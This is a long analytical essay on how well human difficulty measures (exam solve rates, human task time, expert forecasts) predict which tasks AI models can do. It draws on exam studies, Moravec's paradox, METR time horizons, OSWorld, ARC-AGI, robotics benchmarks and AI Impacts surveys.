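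There are three reasons not to read this as a test of difficulty. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models made the ranking by comparing pairs of problems for importance, and the ranking is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next. OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for at least one famous problem, and presumably used more computing power on it. A special case of a famous problem is also more likely to count as a result worth releasing than a special case of a lesser-known one.

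A better test would use difficulty judgments made beforehand, and one such judgment exists. In August, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page, OpenAI's October release then solved many of the 68. Comparing its success rate on these with its rate on the 584 Bloom did not choose would show whether his choice predicted which problems AI can solve. The comparison would have to use the same model and budget, and it could not separate difficulty from interest, because Bloom chose for both.

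The release also contains a result whose difficulty experts had judged very precisely. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie on one line. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that these zeros lie within a strip around the line. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis itself. The weaker statement follows from the hypothesis, so it had to be proved first or at the same time. Calegari's remark implies that the two were about equally hard, and this was nearly right. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, about six weeks after OpenAI's release.

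## Exam questions: human item difficulty and language model accuracy

Hundreds or thousands of people have answered a typical exam question under the same conditions, so its difficulty can be measured from their answers instead of estimated by experts. This makes exams useful for checking whether language models get the same questions wrong as people do. Human and model difficulty are positively correlated on nearly every exam, but less strongly than on METR's software tasks.

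### How test makers measure difficulty

Test makers use either the solve rate, which depends on who took the test, or a difficulty estimate from item response theory. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, describe a common version of the theory for multiple-choice tests, which makes room for guessing:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

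As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates test takers. The new term, c, is the chance that someone with no idea picks the right answer. On a scale where the average student has an ability of 0, that student has a 45% chance of correctly answering a four-option question with c = 0.25, a = 1 and b = 1. A student with an ability of 1 has a 63% chance. A stronger class would have a higher solve rate, but b would stay the same.

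Comparing people and models question by question requires one of these measures for every question, not just an average score. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, also kept the full wording and scoring rules, recorded who had taken each test, and left out questions that depend on pictures.

Estimates of a question's difficulty are usually noisier for models than for people. In trials for the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 students answer each question, so a solve rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If 21 models each answer the question once, the standard error is 11 points. Models from the same developer also tend to make the same mistakes, so 21 models provide less information than 21 unrelated people.

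### From small networks to GPT-4

*Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (Lalor, Wu and colleagues, 2017) found that questions that were easier for people were also easier for neural networks. The researchers measured difficulty for people using answers from about 1,000 crowd workers, who had judged whether one sentence follows from another (180 pairs) and whether phrases from film reviews are positive or negative (134 phrases). They trained three kinds of network on different amounts of data, from 100 examples to more than 500,000. More training data generally improved the networks' results on easy questions faster than on hard ones. On the hardest film-review phrases, two of the networks got worse with more data.

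Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information. They asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and used the answers to rate every question's difficulty from 0 to 100. Accuracy fell clearly as this rating rose, except for BLOOM models on addition. But the models also failed some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on medium and hard questions. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw models, but their errors matched human difficulty less well.

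Addition provides an example of each kind of mismatch. The study rates a sum by how many times one has to carry a digit, and this one requires nine carries:

1893603010323501638430 + 98832380858765261900

Its difficulty is 98.67, so people expect almost everyone to get it wrong. Yet some models could by then add numbers more than twice as long. Such a model could still fail when the prompt was "Add 3913 and 92", but might get the same sum right if the prompt was "3913 + 92 =". The change in wording would hardly matter to a person. The sum takes only two carries, for which the study's published examples imply a difficulty of about 50. That seems too high for anyone with pencil and paper. These ratings are guesses about other people, and the researchers advise caution in reading them.

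After the study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of unreliable answers from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that mismatches with human difficulty persisted, but they were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the mismatches were.

### Four exams and 21 models

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how common they are. The researchers gave 4,183 questions from four exams to 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They used the models' answers to estimate how hard each question was for AI, then compared this with its measured difficulty for real students. The concordance figures below are calculated with the formula given earlier, and the last column is calculated from the published percentages.

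| Exam | Rank correlation | Concordance | Hardest third for students: solved by at least 90% of models | Other questions: solved by at least 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 54% | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 60% | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 60% | 26% | 55% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 63% | 32% | 66% |

On the medical exam, how hard students find a question is a very weak predictor of whether models will miss it. On the other three exams, nearly all models solve the students' hardest questions about half as often as the rest. The SAT figures may understate the link because the data have only three levels of difficulty.

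Few questions were easy for students but hard for most models. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was 0.4% on the Cambridge exam, 1.3% in SAT mathematics and zero on two other exams, or about seven questions out of nearly 1,400 in total. This is compatible with the 2024 results, because an easy question that one model in five gets wrong isn't counted here, although the error would still worry someone who relies on that model.

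Säuberli and colleagues compared the probability that a model assigned to the correct option with the share of students who answered correctly. This probability is a finer measure than right or wrong answers because it can vary even among questions the model gets right. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,053 reading, history and economics questions. Agreement was strongest on Cambridge reading questions for intermediate learners, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. Larger models did not agree more closely with students. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models gave the correct option a higher probability on the questions that children found harder. Each comparison covered only one school grade or language level, and such a narrow range of difficulty lowers correlations.

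Other collections give similar figures. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between expert difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' average accuracy. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation was 0.57 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.47 for GPT-5, but 19 data points are too few to establish a difference between the two models.

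### Asking models what students find hard

Trying out questions on hundreds of students is expensive, so test makers would like to use language models to estimate difficulty instead. Forecasters might be tempted to do the same for tasks nobody has timed.

Li and colleagues showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the difficulty measured on students. More capable models did better up to a point, with correlations of 0.04 for the smallest Llama 2 model, 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-5. The models' estimates were closer to each other than to the student data. They also poorly predicted the models' own errors. Given one question a model had failed and one it had solved, the model rated the failed one as harder only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

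Language models also tend to underestimate how hard exam questions are for students. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The best models ranked the questions in roughly the right order, but the models systematically rated them as easier than they were. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 labelled reading and writing questions most accurately, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate their difficulty. A model that can easily answer nearly every question may have little basis for judging where students will go wrong.

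Role-play works better in some cases. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had open models play whole classrooms of students with different abilities on US national mathematics tests. Gemma predicted real difficulty better than Llama and Qwen, although it is weaker at mathematics. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction questions that 536 students had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical student would, the difficulty order implied by its errors had a correlation of only 0.24 with the real one. The correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when they specified which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary student had mastered. The model can evidently identify which skills a question needs. The result doesn't show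 that the model's own errors follow the same order, because the researchers had told it which skills to lack.

### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty figure doesn't show why a question is hard. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rate each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. One scale follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. The scales run from 0 to 5 and above, and as a rule of thumb each step up means about a tenth as many people could meet the demand. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

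The study covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 15 models. Success fell along an S-shaped curve as the demands increased. For each model, the researchers trained a statistical predictor to work out from the ratings which questions that model would solve. An earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, reports how often the predictor gave a solved question a higher chance of success than a failed one:

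| Questions to predict | Correct order, weighted average of 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| Tasks left out of training | 81% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 75% |

Stronger models were easier to predict, up to a point. On familiar tasks, predictive accuracy was 79% for Babbage, an early OpenAI model, 88% for GPT-4o and 85% for o1. It also dropped more on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for other models.

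These percentages are hard to compare with the concordance on the four exams, though they look better. The predictor learned how much each demand matters to each model from thousands of that model's own results, and the benchmarks cover a far wider range of difficulty than one exam. Counting only pairs in which the model solved one question and failed the other also leaves out many close cases.

The ratings help explain results that would be puzzling on a single scale. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 62% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 59% on GPQA's science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier half of OlymMATH but more knowledge of science, so neither test is simply harder than the other.

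Romero and colleagues checked the tenfold steps against real solve rates from international school tests and other public data. None of these samples represents the whole world, so they used a language model to adjust the rates for differences in age, schooling and other factors. On the corrected scales, AI models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This finding depends on the language model's adjustments being roughly right, but it fits the results on the medical exam.

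### When human time stops predicting success

METR averaged two experts' recorded times for each question in GPQA Diamond. The link between these times and model accuracy weakened as models improved. Questions that took experts longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but human time made little difference to the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR warns that the test has few questions and a narrow range of times. The times are also doubtful because experts average only about 70% on these questions, according to Romero and colleagues, and METR did not adjust the times for wrong answers, although it did on some other tests. A question that both experts quickly got wrong would therefore count as one that takes little time.

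Even if human times were measured perfectly, their link to model accuracy could weaken for reasons unrelated to how hard the questions are for models. Suppose half of a test's questions take people 10 minutes and half take 80 minutes, and all have four options. Success follows METR's curve with its average slope of 0.6 per doubling, plus an allowance for guessing. A weaker model has a 50% time horizon of 50 minutes, and a stronger one has a horizon of 1,000 minutes. In the rows with faulty questions, 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and both models are marked wrong on those questions.

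| Model and test | 10-minute questions | 80-minute questions | Measured slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no faulty questions | 85% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Weaker model, 5% faulty | 81% | 52% | 0.54 |
| Stronger model, no faulty questions | 99% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Stronger model, 5% faulty | 94% | 88% | 0.25 |

Without faulty questions, the stronger model's success rate falls by 6 percentage points between the two lengths, compared with 30 for the weaker one. The slope is the same for both models, but a test with a few dozen questions of each length would often fail to detect the stronger model's decline. This is a ceiling effect, and harder questions or a larger test would make the link between length and success detectable again.

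Faulty questions are a bigger problem, because they flatten the stronger model's curve itself. Over half of that model's remaining errors are on questions with a wrong answer key, and wrong keys are as common among short questions as among long ones. If only 5% of questions have a wrong key, the slope falls to the level below which METR considers the link with human time too weak to estimate a time horizon. Adding more questions of the same quality would make the estimate of this misleading slope more precise without correcting it. METR listed faulty answer keys as a possible cause of the flat curve it found for o3-mini on GPQA Diamond, but had not tested this.

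A faulty question can also look hard for people when it isn't. Lalor and colleagues' film-review phrases include "a sleepy afternoon rental" that "gets the job done". The official label is negative, although one could easily read the phrase as mild praise. Its difficulty is 1.78, so with a = 1 and no guessing, the average crowd worker would agree with the label only 14% of the time. A network that has learned the labelers' habits could get this phrase "right" without understanding it any better than the workers did.

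When strong models from different developers all give the same wrong answer to a question, the question itself may be faulty. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found such shared errors on the hardest questions of a test where five models scored close to the maximum. Some of these questions concerned areas where the science is still changing, so the official answers may be out of date. Others required reasoning about probabilities, and the models may have been wrong on those. Shared training data can also produce identical mistakes, so a person still has to check each question.

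Neither ceiling effects nor faulty questions seem sufficient to explain why the correlation between student difficulty and model accuracy differed across Li and colleagues' four exams. The SAT mathematics exam had a larger share of questions that at least 90% of the models solved (55%, compared with 36% on the Cambridge exam), yet its correlation was higher. The medical exam had the largest share, at 76%. Even if all of these questions had tied for easiest, perfect agreement on the rest would have given a rank correlation of about 0.75. Chance errors by the models would lower this, though probably not to the observed 0.13.

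Medical questions are probably hard for people and models for different reasons. Many students miss a question because they never learned or have forgotten a fact, while language models are trained on far more medical text than any student reads. The smallest Llama 2 model got 71% of the medical questions right but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions. Some of the exam questions may also have been in the models' training data, which might explain why GPT-3.5 scored 87% on the medical exam and the generally stronger o4-mini only 78%.

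In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), models' scores fell on eight of nine subtests as the questions got harder. The exception was vocabulary, where the later questions use rarer words. A model has probably read these words many times, even though a person may never have come across them.

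## Perception, computer use and movement: easy for people, hard for machines

Exams and contests mostly test abilities that people have to study for. People can recognise a face or pick up a cup without studying, yet for decades computers were much worse at these things than at arithmetic or chess. If that pattern is general, how hard people find a task could be a misleading guide to whether AI can do it, because the tasks people find easiest would be among the last that AI learns to do.

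### Moravec's observation

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old child. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* gives a rough idea of the gap in early machines. Computers in the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks. When programmed to reason, they only matched a single beginner at a very narrow task, and with a robot arm they needed hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks.

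Moravec's explanation was that the brain's systems for sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that both feel effortless, while reasoning feels hard because people are still bad at it. On this view, the effort a task takes a person partly reflects how well evolution prepared people for it, which does little to predict how hard the task is for a machine.

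A skill's age doesn't fully explain why machines find it hard. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition for a skill to be hard for machines, which is that being better at it must have greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Almost everyone is then about equally good at the skill, and people tend to call it easy. This suggests measuring the gap between an average person and the best people after the same amount of training, rather than how long people take. Erdil expects AI to take over tasks with a large gap sooner, and predicted in December 2024 that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics would come before plumbing and surgery.

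### Which tasks do researchers notice?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He argues that researchers aren't interested in the thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring how bright an image is, and do little serious work on the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the tasks that are harder for people will seem to be easier for AI.

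This kind of selection can make a positive correlation look negative. Suppose human and AI difficulty have a correlation of 0.5 across all tasks, and label the easier half of tasks on each measure "easy" and the rest "hard". Two thirds of tasks will then have the same label on both measures. If researchers discuss only one in five of those tasks but all of the others, 71% of the tasks they discuss will be easy for one and hard for the other. Among the discussed tasks, the correlation between the two labels will be −0.43.

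Telling the two accounts apart would require a sample of tasks that nobody chose with AI in mind, such as everything a group of people did in a week. Researchers would time people on each task and have AI systems try all of them. If the paradox holds for tasks in general, AI should do better on the tasks that people find harder. If only a weaker version holds, in which perception and movement put AI at a disadvantage, AI should do worse on tasks that involve them than on reasoning tasks that take people equally long. If the pattern comes entirely from how the tasks were selected, neither effect should appear.

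Nobody has run this test. The O\*NET list of occupational tasks is a suitable starting point, but the MIT study of office work kept only tasks that a language model could help with, and so left out most physical ones.

Narayanan also argues that the paradox is a poor basis for forecasts. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until about 2012, when results improved dramatically. The main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec's book came out. This is a good argument against treating perception as permanently out of reach. It is a weaker argument against the claim that machines master tasks like chess before perception, since a computer had beaten the world chess champion 15 years earlier.

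### METR's comparison of domains

METR's July 2025 study of nine benchmarks comes closest to testing the weaker version. It puts software, mathematics, science questions, computer use and other work on the same scale of human time. METR ran almost no new trials with people and mostly took human times from existing data. For OSWorld, a test of short tasks on a desktop computer, it used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher did 28 problems with a timer and got 24 right.

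Many benchmarks publish only one overall score for each AI model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of the model's success curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own software tasks, 0.6 per doubling of human time, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if every task on a benchmark takes people two minutes and a model succeeds on 30% of them, the assumed slope gives a 50% time horizon of 45 seconds. If the true slope were 0.25, the horizon would be about 11 seconds.

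On software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. Misplaced clicks are one possible reason. They occurred in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, often after the model had planned the right steps. METR notes that they may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying code.

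The gap does not seem to have closed since. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 83.5% of tasks in a revised version of the original OSWorld. The median task in the original takes people about two minutes. If every task took that long, METR's method would give a horizon of about 13 minutes. On the new benchmark's tasks of under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 complete 20% to 24%, which implies a horizon of about 7 minutes if a typical task in that group takes half an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, 55 to 100 times as long. This comparison is rough and depends heavily on the assumed slope. With a slope of 0.25, the 13-minute horizon would become three hours.

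METR used a different method for driving. It counted an hour of driving with Tesla's driver-assistance system as a success if the driver never had to take over. It estimated driving time from the distances that drivers reported, assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It also assumed a constant failure rate, as in the exponential model for Project Euler, so the 50% horizon is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the average driving time between failures. METR found that this horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

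That is much slower than in the other domains, but the data come from one company, and METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead. Drivers may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work. The study assumes a constant failure rate, so it can't show whether longer drives are harder than their length implies. A 50% horizon is also of little use to a passenger. A car with a ten-hour horizon would have a 99% chance of finishing a trip without help only if the trip took less than nine minutes.

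### Long videos and the rule for leaving benchmarks out

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope relating success to task length was below 0.25 per doubling. This ruled out Video-MME, which asks questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in these groups last 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14. Extending the line would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

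Perhaps most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. To check this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on all 3,000 questions in another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a viewer needs. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling in the length of those parts (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3). METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video, so the model has no extra chances to make a mistake.

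We can learn little about human time from these results, because nobody measured how long people take to answer the questions. But the results do affect how to read METR's main chart. The rule removes benchmarks on which task length barely matters, so the chart can't show how often human time predicts AI success. METR could apply the rule only where it had results for tasks of different lengths, which it lacked for OSWorld. The first item on its list of future experiments is to get results for individual tasks on OSWorld, WebArena and a robotics benchmark.

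### Quick and slow tasks on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, allows such a comparison for computer use. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an AI agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails keep arriving.

The benchmark's makers sorted the tasks by human time, using estimates from two annotators who timed each one. A task is easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. They measured difficulty for agents by the average score of five models, with partial credit for each part of a task an agent gets right. A task is easy for agents if this average is above 0.7 and hard if it is below 0.3. The percentages below are theirs, but the counts are inferred, as the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 108 tasks.

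| Human time | Tasks | Hard for agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 4 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 29 | 76.3% |

Longer tasks are more often hard for agents, and a trend this strong would arise by chance only about once in 40 tries. When each task that is hard for agents is compared with each task that is not, excluding pairs from the same row, the hard task takes people longer in 1,074 of 1,529 pairs, or 70%. The share is only slightly higher, three in four, for METR's software tasks longer than a minute.

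The 44.4% figure is based on four tasks out of nine, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. It has attracted attention because it seems to show that AI fails at much of what people find easy. However, Moravec had in mind skills that a one-year-old has, whereas a task here can take a skilled user 25 minutes.

The cut-offs for agents matter even more. A partial score of 0.3 doesn't correspond to two hours of human work, so a task can be labelled "easy" for people and "hard" for agents even if agents find every longer task harder, in which case there are no inversions. The labels also depend on which models were tested. The models in the study had average scores between about 21% and 55%, so the 0.3 cut-off falls within their range. OpenAI has since reported an average partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks that needs no internet access. By the same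 cut-offs, the average task in that subset is now easy for AI, although it takes people as long as before.

Length makes a larger difference under the stricter standard of completing the whole task. Success falls from 20–24% on tasks under 45 minutes to at most 10% on tasks of about two and a half hours, which implies a slope of at least 0.4 per doubling. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. If longer tasks have more parts to check, full completion will fall with length even when each part is no harder. An agent that gets each part right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten parts of a task right, but only a 13% chance with 40 parts.

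### Puzzles made to be easy for people

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to find tasks that people can do and AI can't. In the first two versions, the solver sees examples of a coloured grid changing and must work out the rule. The third consists of small turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. For each level, the human standard is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

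When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. The advantage for people lasted about six months. These are some of the scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
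| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump comes from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. With the better setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

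These puzzles prove that inversions exist, since the models that scored below 1% in March could already do software tasks that take people hours. But the puzzles can't show how common inversions are. Suppose AI can do all but 20 of 1,000 tasks that ordinary people find easy. AI would score zero on a benchmark made of those 20. It would also score zero if it failed at 500 of the 1,000 and the designers picked 20 of those. Estimating the share of easy tasks that AI fails requires knowing how many candidate tasks the designers rejected because AI could do them.

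Replacing each version once AI has mastered it adds to the problem, because the newest version will nearly always show a large gap, even if such gaps are becoming rarer or closing faster. The dates when AI masters each version are more informative, because they show how long a gap lasts after someone has found it.

### Robots

Moravec's observation should hold best for movement, and robots still fail at some ordinary jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

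GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Most adults could load a dish in seconds, and many would need longer to work out the abacus sum.

Not every result fits Moravec's paradox. Walking was one of his examples, yet all the models walked the robot to its goal without trouble when it had nothing to move. In this test, the models seem to struggle with handling objects, especially soft or awkwardly shaped ones. Human time can't explain the difference between the tasks, because Artificial Analysis doesn't report how long people take. The times would probably all be short anyway, with little variation for fitting a success curve.

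*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a similar split in another simulation. Four leading language models beat a specialised robot-control system at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than it at jobs like opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When told to hold it by the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. At least in that case, the model could already make the movement but lacked a piece of everyday knowledge about pots.

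Specialists have also overestimated how hard household tasks are for robots. In an interview with Scientific American, a roboticist recalls expecting robots to need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both using only cameras, by training on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot.

Progress in robotics has recently sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. On tasks that require precision, robot systems made no measurable progress against a reference model called π0 in the year to August, but the leading system's odds of beating π0 rose 21-fold in the next three months. A forecast based on that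 flat year would have been badly wrong. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

### Within one domain and between two

In software and computer use, researchers have recorded both human times and AI results. In each domain, the task that takes people longer is also harder for AI in about 70% to 75% of pairs. For driving, METR assumed this relationship. For video, nobody has timed people, and the robot tasks are too similar in length to test it. So it is still unknown whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI within the domains that Moravec wrote about.

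Comparing tasks from different domains is much riskier. Suppose a computer-use task is as hard for AI as a software task that takes people 50 times as long, which is within METR's range. Suppose also that human times have the same distribution in both domains, with 80% of tasks within a factor of 11 of the typical length, and that human time orders 75% of pairs correctly within each domain. Now pick one task from each domain:

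| Which task takes people longer | How often it is also harder for AI |
|---|---|
| The computer-use task | 98% |
| The software task | 27% |
| Both cases together | 63% |

The errors are lopsided, which the overall figure doesn't show. When the software task takes people longer than the computer-use task, human time gives the wrong order in almost three quarters of pairs. A developer who waits until AI can do short computer-use tasks before worrying about a long software task may therefore get no warning. If the developer instead uses software tasks to warn about computer use, the warning may come years early.

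A forecaster who knew the factor of 50 could correct for it by multiplying every computer-use time by 50 before comparing tasks. In this example, that would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs back to 75%. But METR's estimates of the factor range from 40 to 100 and depend on an assumed slope. There is no estimate for robots, and given the uneven progress Playground reports, a factor measured in August would probably have been out of date by November.

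## Expert forecasts of AI milestones compared with what happened

Human task time poorly predicts whether AI will manage a robot task or a software task first. Experts who forecast a date for each task can account for the difference between the two kinds of task, and for anything else they know about AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that asked AI researchers for such dates. The 2016 forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

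### Three surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. Each respondent saw four milestones drawn at random from a list of 32, so each milestone has only 24 to 52 answers.

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the milestones. Most of them set a human standard, so a forecast depends on that standard as well as the task. For example, one milestone requires AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and another requires it to beat the best human players at new levels of the game Angry Birds.

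Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. They called the year in which the average curve reached 50% the median date.

The order of the milestones depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Those who gave years expected AI to have a 50% chance of writing a good school history essay within 7 years and simple Python programs within 10. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 50% for the Python programs and only 25% for the essay.

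The later surveys repeated all 32 milestones with minor edits. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and about 250 answers per task. A separate survey from 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), reworded many of the questions, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other surveys.

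### The score in February 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. The experts' probabilities implied about nine, but the experts were less successful at predicting which milestones AI would reach. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits them with foreseeing the AI revolution when nobody else did, which is fair praise for the number of milestones they expected.

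Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every milestone scores 0.25. Changing all the dates by the same factor tests whether the experts' dates were too early or too late overall. Shuffling the dates among the milestones tests whether the experts had the order right. The last two rows are calculated from Levermore's table.

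| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' own | 0.21 |
| Every milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every milestone comes 1.5 times as fast | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled once at random | 0.31 |
| Dates shuffled, average of all possible shuffles | 0.27 |
| The same 28% chance for every milestone | 0.22 |

The experts' dates were about right overall, since moving them earlier or later makes the score worse. The evidence that the experts got the order right is weaker than it appears from Levermore's single shuffle, because that shuffle scored worse than average. Someone who expected nine milestones to be met but had no idea which ones would have given each a 28% chance and scored almost as well as the experts. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down.

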